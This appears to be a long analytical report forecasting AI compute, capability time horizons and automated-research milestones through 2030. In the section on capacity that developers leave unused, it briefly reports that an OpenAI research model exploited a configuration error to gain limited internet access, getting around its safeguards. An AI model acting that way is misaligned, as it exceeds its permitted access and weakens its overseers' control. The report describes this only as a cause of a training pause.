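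Whether enough power is available depends partly on the year. In late 2025, The Information reported that many announced sites would not reach full power for years. Buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of five to seven years, and makers of small ones had almost sold out until 2028. Transformers were so scarce that an OpenAI manager said the company had almost considered assembling its own. At Abilene, the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings without new transmission lines.

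One argument that money will solve the problem is that power costs little compared with the hardware it runs. The computing hardware for a gigawatt costs about $26 billion, and Google writes off its servers over six years. At that rate, each month the hardware sits without power wastes about $360 million, so an owner could pay an extra $2 billion per gigawatt to get power six months sooner and still come out ahead. Developers are buying their own generators. An architect of such systems told The Information that as much as 4 GW of private power projects started in 2025, and that he knew of another 10 GW planned for 2026.

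This argument is convincing for a single company, but less so for the industry over the next two years. When turbine makers have sold everything they can build, a company that pays more takes a turbine from someone else. Higher prices increase the total supply only after manufacturers expand, which could happen in time for 2030 but not for 2027. So power is more likely to delay the capacity companies have promised for the next two years than to limit capacity in 2030, when chip costs may matter more.

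### Construction and permission

Late construction began to show up in spending figures in October 2026. Microsoft had planned to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion. According to UDN, Microsoft said that companies it rents data centres from had delivered late. It then cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion. When late construction pushes spending below plan, the company usually moves the money to a later quarter, as Microsoft did, and its customers are still waiting, so a lower total doesn't necessarily mean that the company wants less compute.

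The delays seem to go well beyond Microsoft. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that 30 to 50 percent of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 may slip to 2027 or later. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-2026 builders had begun work on only half of the sites due by the end of the year. Satellite images, which offer an independent check, showed that on 21 October one of the Texas buildings that the developer IREN had promised to Microsoft still had no backup generators or cooling equipment.

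Even a large slip in one year's construction causes only a modest delay in total compute. Suppose the world's AI compute was going to triple in 2026. If 30 percent of the additions arrive late, it grows 2.4-fold, and if 50 percent arrive late, it doubles. Compute would end the year between two and a half and four and a half months behind schedule. The true delay may be shorter, because careful forecasters already discount announced opening dates.

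Local opposition could cause longer delays. *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, says that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants an immediate moratorium on data-centre development. November's election results could expose half of the proposed AI data-centre additions in the United States to stricter scrutiny. Opponents disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with disruptions ranging from delays to cancellations. OpenAI is now discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

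### Capacity that developers choose not to use

A developer can also have working chips and decide not to use them for its most advanced models. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It moved most of the freed processors to other models, as the earlier figures on Astra showed.

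OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed them on 1 October. Stopping internal use matters for forecasts of automated research because AI systems can't speed up a laboratory's work if its researchers aren't allowed to use them.

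The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so they probably delayed OpenAI's frontier work by less than a month. That is small compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast for 2028 or 2030, but future pauses could be longer. OpenAI paused because its models had become capable enough to get around its safeguards, and such pauses may become more frequent as models get closer to doing research unaided. If so, a forecaster who assumes that pauses are equally likely at any time would underestimate the delay just before models reach that point.

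### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most of the spending forecasts that companies revised during 2026 had been too low:

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | $640 billion or more (January) | $720–740 billion (October) |
| OpenAI's compute spending to 2030 | About $600 billion (February) | About $750 billion (July) |
| OpenAI's compute and infrastructure spending to 2030 | None | About $856 billion (July presentation) |
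| OpenAI's net cash use in 2026 | About $25 billion (February) | About $45 billion (December) |

*OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports the rise to $750 billion, which came in July, the same month as the presentation with the $856 billion figure. If the two figures differ only because the $856 billion includes infrastructure, OpenAI's plan for compute alone rose by 25 percent, not 43 percent.

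The revisions change the implied growth rate less than the totals suggest. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, OpenAI's spending would have to grow by about 45 percent a year to total $600 billion by 2030, 57 percent to total $750 billion, and 65 percent to total $856 billion. Stan points out that partners will pay for much of the construction, which is why OpenAI lowered its projected cash use for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July.

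Forecasts of data-centre electricity use have been both too high and too low. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that American data centres could use more than 100 TWh a year by 2011. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later found that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014, because operators had made their equipment much more efficient. In 2016 the laboratory projected about 73 TWh for 2020, which was too low. EPRI reports that consumption doubled between 2018 and 2023, reaching 176 TWh. Both forecasts largely extended recent growth and failed when that growth changed. More recent revisions have mostly been upward. In late 2025 BloombergNEF raised its forecast of the power American data centres will need in 2035 by nearly 40 percent, months after its previous forecast.

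Projected dates for individual sites have been too early. When The Information visited the Abilene site in late 2025, the developers expected all eight buildings to be running by mid-2026. The last two seem to have started running between September and November. A delay of a few months is quite good for a project of this size.

EPRI forecast that a single training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028. That looks on schedule or slightly early, since Colossus 2 already has more than 1.2 GW of IT power, though several companies share it. The record of the last two years suggests raising published spending forecasts somewhat and moving published opening dates back several months.

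### Three paths to 2030

The following paths show a leading developer's total compute from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. They assume that a dollar buys about 30 percent more compute each year, roughly the historical rate that Epoch AI has found.

**Trend.** The developer's compute triples each year, an 81-fold increase over four years. The world's AI compute grew at this rate in 2025, and OpenAI's has recently grown a little faster. A company that spent $50 billion in 2026 would have to spend about $1.4 trillion in 2030, four times the revenue that OpenAI projects for that year. If the four largest cloud companies kept raising capex by 70 percent a year, they would spend about $6 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth can continue only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy.

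In the **slowdown** case, compute doubles each year and is 16 times as large by 2030. Spending has to grow by about 54 percent a year, to roughly $280 billion in 2030, for a total of about $710 billion from 2026 on. That is close to OpenAI's plans and to the growth that Edelman and Ho expect once lead times lengthen. This would require lenders to keep lending and delays at new sites to stay at a few months.

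In the **stall** scenario, compute doubles in 2027 as builders finish the sites they have already started, then grows by about 30 percent a year because only the chips improve, for a total increase of about 4.4-fold. This could happen if investors stopped increasing their funding after disappointing revenue, or if enough states refused new data centres. A long safety pause could have a similar effect on frontier work even if the data centres were built on time.

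Under the slowdown, the developer has as much compute at the end of 2030 as it would have had in mid-2029 on the trend path. Under the stall, it has only as much as it would have had in spring 2028.

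## Estimating what more compute does for capability

From 2019 to 2025, AI developers' compute and their models' time horizons both grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reconstructed OpenAI's research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that the company's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. This alone doesn't show that compute drives the horizon, because any two quantities that grow steadily for six years will track each other. A steadily growing research staff would have tracked the horizon too. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow needs a reason to think horizon growth would also slow, and an estimate of how much.

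### Time horizons and how fast they grow

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and defines its length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

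Results on individual tasks vary widely around this average. METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The table combines METR estimates listed by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* with a newer one for GPT-6 Astra. The newer estimate comes from The Information, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

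| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025 corresponds to 3.3-fold growth a year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post that projects the trend to 2030, puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months, or eightfold growth a year. The latest figure Faisal relays is 3.6 months.

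The highest values are the least certain. METR has warned on its tracker since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using, because the best models solve most of the tasks and fail too few to show the limit of their ability. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent rate. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

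The data on how long people take to complete long tasks are also weak. When METR (2026) announced an enlarged task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Choices in the statistical model seem to matter less. In a March note, METR (2026) calculated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10 to 15 percent, equivalent to a month of progress or less.

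METR has since built a harder task suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used for the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose human completion times are again estimates. The exponential trend continued, so the acceleration now looks less like an artifact than it did in April, though "a work week" is still a rough figure.

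The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can also show progress after a single test has become too easy for the models. Epoch AI calculates it by combining scores on many benchmarks into one number. Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A four-month doubling time therefore corresponds to about 15 points a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is compatible with the work-week figure, but it assumes that the five-point rule still holds for models more capable than those the rule was based on.

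Naam estimates that 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate, and longer if real-work horizons grow more slowly, as Naam finds they did at OpenAI from June to October. The models of compute and capability below all concern the benchmark horizon.

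### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower compute growth would affect METR's trend. Their model uses logarithmic growth rates, so halving the growth rate of a quantity that quadruples each year means it doubles each year instead.

They start by assuming that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, with *C* for training compute and *A* for the efficiency of algorithms:

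*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Let *γ* be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by one percent. It follows that

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

The next assumption explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of research, in which the rate of progress depends on the resources that go into it and on how much people have already discovered. The only resource in their version is experiment compute *E*:

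rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The parameter *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute stayed constant, each further percentage gain in efficiency would take longer than the one before. Steady progress requires ever more experiments, and in the long run

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, so that *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting this into the second equation gives their main result:

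growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute

Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, *γ* must have been roughly constant too. If *γ* stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

The result depends on the assumption that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress. Labour does not appear in the equation for algorithms, so a laboratory with twice as many researchers and the same hardware would progress no faster. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on existing hardware. They chose the assumption partly to simplify the mathematics, and they say the model applies only while compute remains the bottleneck.

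An appendix adds human researchers to the model. It uses an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research input, and notes that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The correction is small because staff grows much more slowly than compute. If AI made OpenAI's effective research workforce quadruple each year, the same equation would give a slowdown of only about a third.

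### The test on Llama and Qwen

Families of AI models that share the same algorithms but differ in size offer a test of part of the model. If *γ* is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families.

They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that works with less detailed data. This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation.

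The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama sizes on the same body of text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Developers of the models in METR's sample probably kept that ratio closer to constant. To correct for the difference, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

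The slope, *γ*, is about 0.45, so with algorithms held constant, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37 percent, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute. Better algorithms add to this gain. With the appendix's value of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, doubling all research compute lengthens the horizon by about 85 percent once algorithms have improved in response. This is close to the one-for-one relation in OpenAI's historical data.

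This is decent evidence for a constant *γ*, but two model families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. A slightly curved line fits the data better (R-squared of 0.972) and would mean that each further doubling of compute helps less. The test also can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, because it holds the algorithms constant. That dependence is still an assumption in the model, and it accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

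### Dating a one-month horizon

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards.

In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. The delays are longer with the curved line, rising from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50%, for example.

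OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, but in this model the horizon's growth rate depends only on how fast compute grows. Allowing for falling compute prices, the February plan of $600 billion implies that OpenAI's compute grows about 1.9-fold a year, and the $856 billion plan about 2.1-fold. Both are well below the historical rate of about 3.3-fold. The horizon would therefore double every 13 months under the February plan and every 11 months under the larger one, compared with every seven months in Whitfill and colleagues' baseline. If OpenAI spends more of the money early, the horizon will grow faster at first and slow down more later.

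The seven-month baseline already looks too slow. Starting from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, that trend would have reached a 40-hour working week in about October 2027. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, AI reached that length about a year earlier. Faster progress also reduces the delay from a slowdown that starts in 2028, since milestones reached before then aren't delayed.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the highest value that METR's earlier suite could measure reliably. One month of work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI reaches the one-month horizon in about 14 months. If compute growth halves immediately, each doubling takes eight months and AI reaches that horizon in 27 months. If the model starts with a 40-hour horizon, only about two doublings remain, which would take 8 months without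 a slowdown and 16 or 17 with one.

The same calculation applies to the three paths for a developer's compute to 2030. If the time horizon doubles every four months when compute triples each year, AI goes from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon in 14 months on the trend path. This takes 21 months on the slowdown path, where compute doubles each year, and about 37 months on the stall path, where compute doubles for one year and then grows by 30 percent a year.

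*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending these trends much past one month of work, because AI may by then be speeding up research and because compute growth may slow around 2030. Faster research would make the date earlier, and slower compute growth would make it later.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute. Suppose that each year training compute quadruples and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, and that researchers would find the same improvements with any amount of hardware. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by only about 26 percent, because the contribution from algorithms doesn't change.

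| What drives algorithmic progress | Slowdown in horizon growth if compute growth halves | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone | 50% | 27 months |
| Experiment compute and human staff | 45% | 25 months |
| Neither (progress continues regardless) | 26% | 18 months |

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that algorithmic gains depend on compute, though for a different reason. They compared LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, with Transformers, the design behind current language models. To reach a low standard of performance, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers. To reach a higher standard, they needed 29 times as much, and at the scale of large training runs in 2017, about 77 times.

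Some algorithms, such as the Transformer, become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and attributed 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. These were the move to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, which better balances the size of a model with the amount of text it learns from.

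These findings support Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion more than their explanation for it. If efficiency rises with the size of training runs, slower growth in compute also slows the gains from algorithms already in use, even if experiments are not the bottleneck. But a few large inventions produced most of the gains, and nobody can use a spending plan to predict the next invention as important as the Transformer. The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 rely on a very long extrapolation.

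### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues reached a similar figure by calculating how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed horizons, then subtracting the growth of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues instead tested individual improvements on small models and added estimates from other research. They also cite a 2020 estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the compute needed for one level of image recognition fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019.

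| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's 50% horizon | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text with small models, 2012–2023 | Less than 1.5× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |

The first two central estimates are close, but Whitfill and colleagues' interval is so wide that the agreement means little. Their figure also depends on the slope estimated from Llama and Qwen. If the slope were steeper, less effective compute, and so less algorithmic progress, would be needed to explain the same horizons.

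The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The horizon also reflects post-training, including reinforcement learning. A forecaster who uses the lower figure should therefore add something for post-training, which the figure from horizons already includes.

The estimated gain from better algorithms depends even more on the scale of the models. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small models over the whole period, compared with about 22,000-fold in Ho and colleagues' analysis. At the scale of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. The figure also depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. If everyone had used the same Transformer since 2017 and only increased its compute, the measured gain over an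 LSTM would have grown every year without any new algorithms, while the gain over an early Transformer would have been zero.

Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can also exaggerate the total. Gundlach and colleagues got a 21.7-fold gain this way, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Estimates can be too low as well, because researchers can easily miss improvements that companies keep secret.

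A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by using a growth rate for algorithms only with the measure of capability it came from. For example, combining Gundlach and colleagues' small-model figure with the horizon slope would predict much slower growth than METR has observed.

### GPT-5, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier, but probably used less training compute. This contradicts the idea that each better model needs a larger training run. It is less clearly a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting model, which covers all research compute. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the total could keep rising even if one run was smaller. Experiments run with the rest may have led to a better training method.

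That defence conflicts with the model's assumption that training and experiment compute grow together. Suppose experiment compute quadruples in a year while training compute only doubles, and training starts with a tenth of the total. With the appendix's value for *λ*/*β*, the horizon should grow about 22 percent more slowly than the main equation predicts. GPT-5's horizon instead grew faster than the earlier trend.

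Between o1 and GPT-5, the horizon grew from 40 minutes to three hours. With a slope of 0.45, that requires about 27 times as much effective compute in eight months, when the usual growth of compute and algorithms would supply about 6 times. The model can explain this only if algorithms improved by an unusually large amount. Because it measures algorithmic progress as whatever compute leaves unexplained, it can fit almost any surprise of this kind afterwards, but it could not have predicted GPT-5 from a compute forecast.

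Reinforcement learning probably explains some of the extra progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, developers can increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than total compute. Raising the share from 1 percent to 50 percent multiplies reinforcement learning compute by 50, on top of any growth in the total, but developers can do this only once.

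The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. It could still come in 2027, in which case extrapolating the four-month doubling time to 2028 would give dates that are too early, even if compute stayed on trend.

Models such as o1 also reason at length before answering, which uses inference compute. Whitfill and colleagues leave inference out of their compute figures, so they count gains from longer reasoning as gains from better algorithms. A forecaster should check whether a company could afford to run many copies of a model at the reasoning length that produced its benchmark horizon.

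### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Anthropic's recent progress is a more serious challenge to proportionality. In an 11-week study of the company's internal data, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that these could not explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

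Whitfill and colleagues' model could still be right if experiment compute, which METR's statement about training does not cover, had grown much faster. If training compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, experiment compute would have had to grow about 30-fold in a year to explain a 1.9-fold acceleration. That seems very unlikely, because although Anthropic moved compute towards research, the share of its compute costs going to research and internal use rose only from about half to at least 66 percent. The more natural explanation is that labour, now including AI labour, matters after all.

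The size of the acceleration is uncertain, however. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR also cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

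The public record is more ambiguous. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of released models could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A 1.3-fold acceleration, the bottom of METR's range, would have required experiment compute to grow only about sevenfold in a year. A company expanding quickly and shifting compute towards research might have managed that.

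## Deciding what capability counts as automated research

Two forecasters can agree on every figure for spending and compute and still give dates decades apart if they have different milestones in mind. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics as an example. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every human occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should follow the first fairly soon. Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

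The AI Futures Project has mostly given up the term "general AI" for this reason and forecasts narrower milestones instead.

### The main milestones

The table lists the milestones roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | Test | Who would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI, which says it got there by September 2026 |
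| Automated coder (AI Futures) | Replaces all the human coders in a leading AI project, using 5% of the project's compute | Nobody directly, since it compares two imaginary versions of a project |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | OpenAI, which is aiming for March 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures) | Does all AI research, with the research taste of the best human researcher | Nobody directly, for the same reason |
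| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures) | Could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation | Employers, in principle |
| General AI (2023 survey) | Outperforms people at every task without help | Each respondent, by their own reading |

OpenAI's milestones are the loosest. When Sam Altman announced them, he called both target dates "plausible", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The definition of the intern includes no success rate, so a system that finishes one in five of the longer tasks might qualify. It is also unclear how much supervision the automated researcher will need. It may be little more than an automated coder that also designs experiments if people still choose the research questions, but it comes close to the superhuman AI researcher if it chooses them itself.

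The AI Futures Project defines its milestones more exactly. It counts a system as an automated coder if a present-day AI project would go just as fast with the system and no human coders as with its human coders and no AI. This is easier than matching today's coders, who already use AI, so a company could reach the milestone and still have good reasons to employ programmers. It is also easier than the "superhuman coder" milestone in the original AI 2027 forecast. That system had to be as productive as a coding staff in which everyone was as good as the best coder, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Comparisons between the project's older and newer dates need to allow for this change.

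For the superhuman AI researcher, the project also has to measure research taste, which it expresses as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In its model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. A system qualifies if an AI project would do as well with it as with a staff made up entirely of top-level researchers. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, published median dates for the two milestones that were only a year apart, 2030 and 2031. That gap depends on how good automated coders already are at choosing experiments, and there is very little data on this.

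### Turning a time horizon into a milestone

No benchmark measures whether a system could replace a company's coders. The AI Futures model gets around this in four steps:

- It converts the trend in METR's time horizons over the years into a trend over effective compute.
- The forecaster picks the horizon that an automated coder would need.
- The model extends the trend to that horizon and reads off the effective compute required.
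- It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-curve, which reaches 100 percent at that level of compute and fits an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

The second step is a judgement, and forecasters differ widely. Kokotajlo required three years of skilled human work, then lowered this to one year in 2026. His colleague Eli Lifland has used about 125 years.

Kokotajlo's change from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the automated coder forward by about six months if each doubling takes four months, or about 11 months if each takes seven. The table below starts from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of roughly 40 hours in September 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

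| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings | Doublings that get faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 | April 2027 |
| One year | 5.6 | July 2028 | December 2029 | Early 2028 |
| Three years | 7.2 | Early 2029 | November 2030 | June 2028 |
| 125 years | 12.6 | November 2030 | Early 2034 | February 2029 |

These dates are probably too early for the AI Futures model, which uses 80% horizons. An AI system's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, and every factor of two between them adds one doubling to each row. If the doubling time is constant, the gaps between the rows stay the same.

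If the trend speeds up, the choice of requirement matters much less. Raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years delays the milestone by more than two years if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, but by less than one year if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With that speedup, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so even an extremely high requirement delays the date only a little.

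Kokotajlo thinks AI's time horizon should eventually grow faster than steady doubling. He interprets a horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person. If AI will one day beat people at coding tasks of any length, its horizon on this definition must become infinite, which steady doubling can't achieve. Assuming steady doubling, with his other assumptions unchanged, moved his model's date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030. But he doubts that the other assumptions should stay unchanged, because someone who expects steady doubling must mean something else by a long horizon, and may need to require a different horizon for the automated coder. A forecaster therefore shouldn't take the requirement from one model and the shape of the trend from another.

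The longest requirements are also hard to interpret. One commenter on the AI Futures post asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could do a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person gets, or with less. The commenter also thinks both three years and 125 years are far more than a system needs before coding stops being the main limit on research. Another commenter replies that a high number may be reasonable to allow for tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people pick up on the job and short benchmark tasks don't require.

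The gap between benchmarks and real work is a better argument for a high requirement. If Naam's 33-fold ratio between benchmark horizons and those on OpenAI's internal tasks held, a benchmark horizon of 125 years would correspond to just under four years of real work, and a requirement of one year on real work would become 33 years on the benchmark. The ratio could easily shrink as companies learn to use agents better, so it is a rough correction at best. A forecaster who has already set a high requirement because benchmarks are too easy would count the same problem twice by also delaying the date.

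Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If researchers had measured this every six months for several years, he could estimate when an engineer with AI would do the work of ten, without choosing a horizon. Nobody has such a series, and it would have to come from controlled measurements, because METR has found that people consistently overestimate how much AI helps them.

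### How much AI research AI already does

AI systems are saturating benchmarks of research skills faster than they are taking over research jobs. CORE-Bench gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic cautions that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests other measures, such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. A forecaster could use data on researchers' time to check whether the automated coder has arrived, since researchers should spend almost no time on coding once it has.

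Anthropic has published the most direct measure so far in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

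All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The rise is too large for moderate errors in the ratings to erase, but the index is a poor basis for predicting when AI research will be automated. An S-curve through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August passes 90 percent early in 2027. Even then, a person would still be supervising each of those tasks, and the remaining 10 percent might include most of the important decisions.

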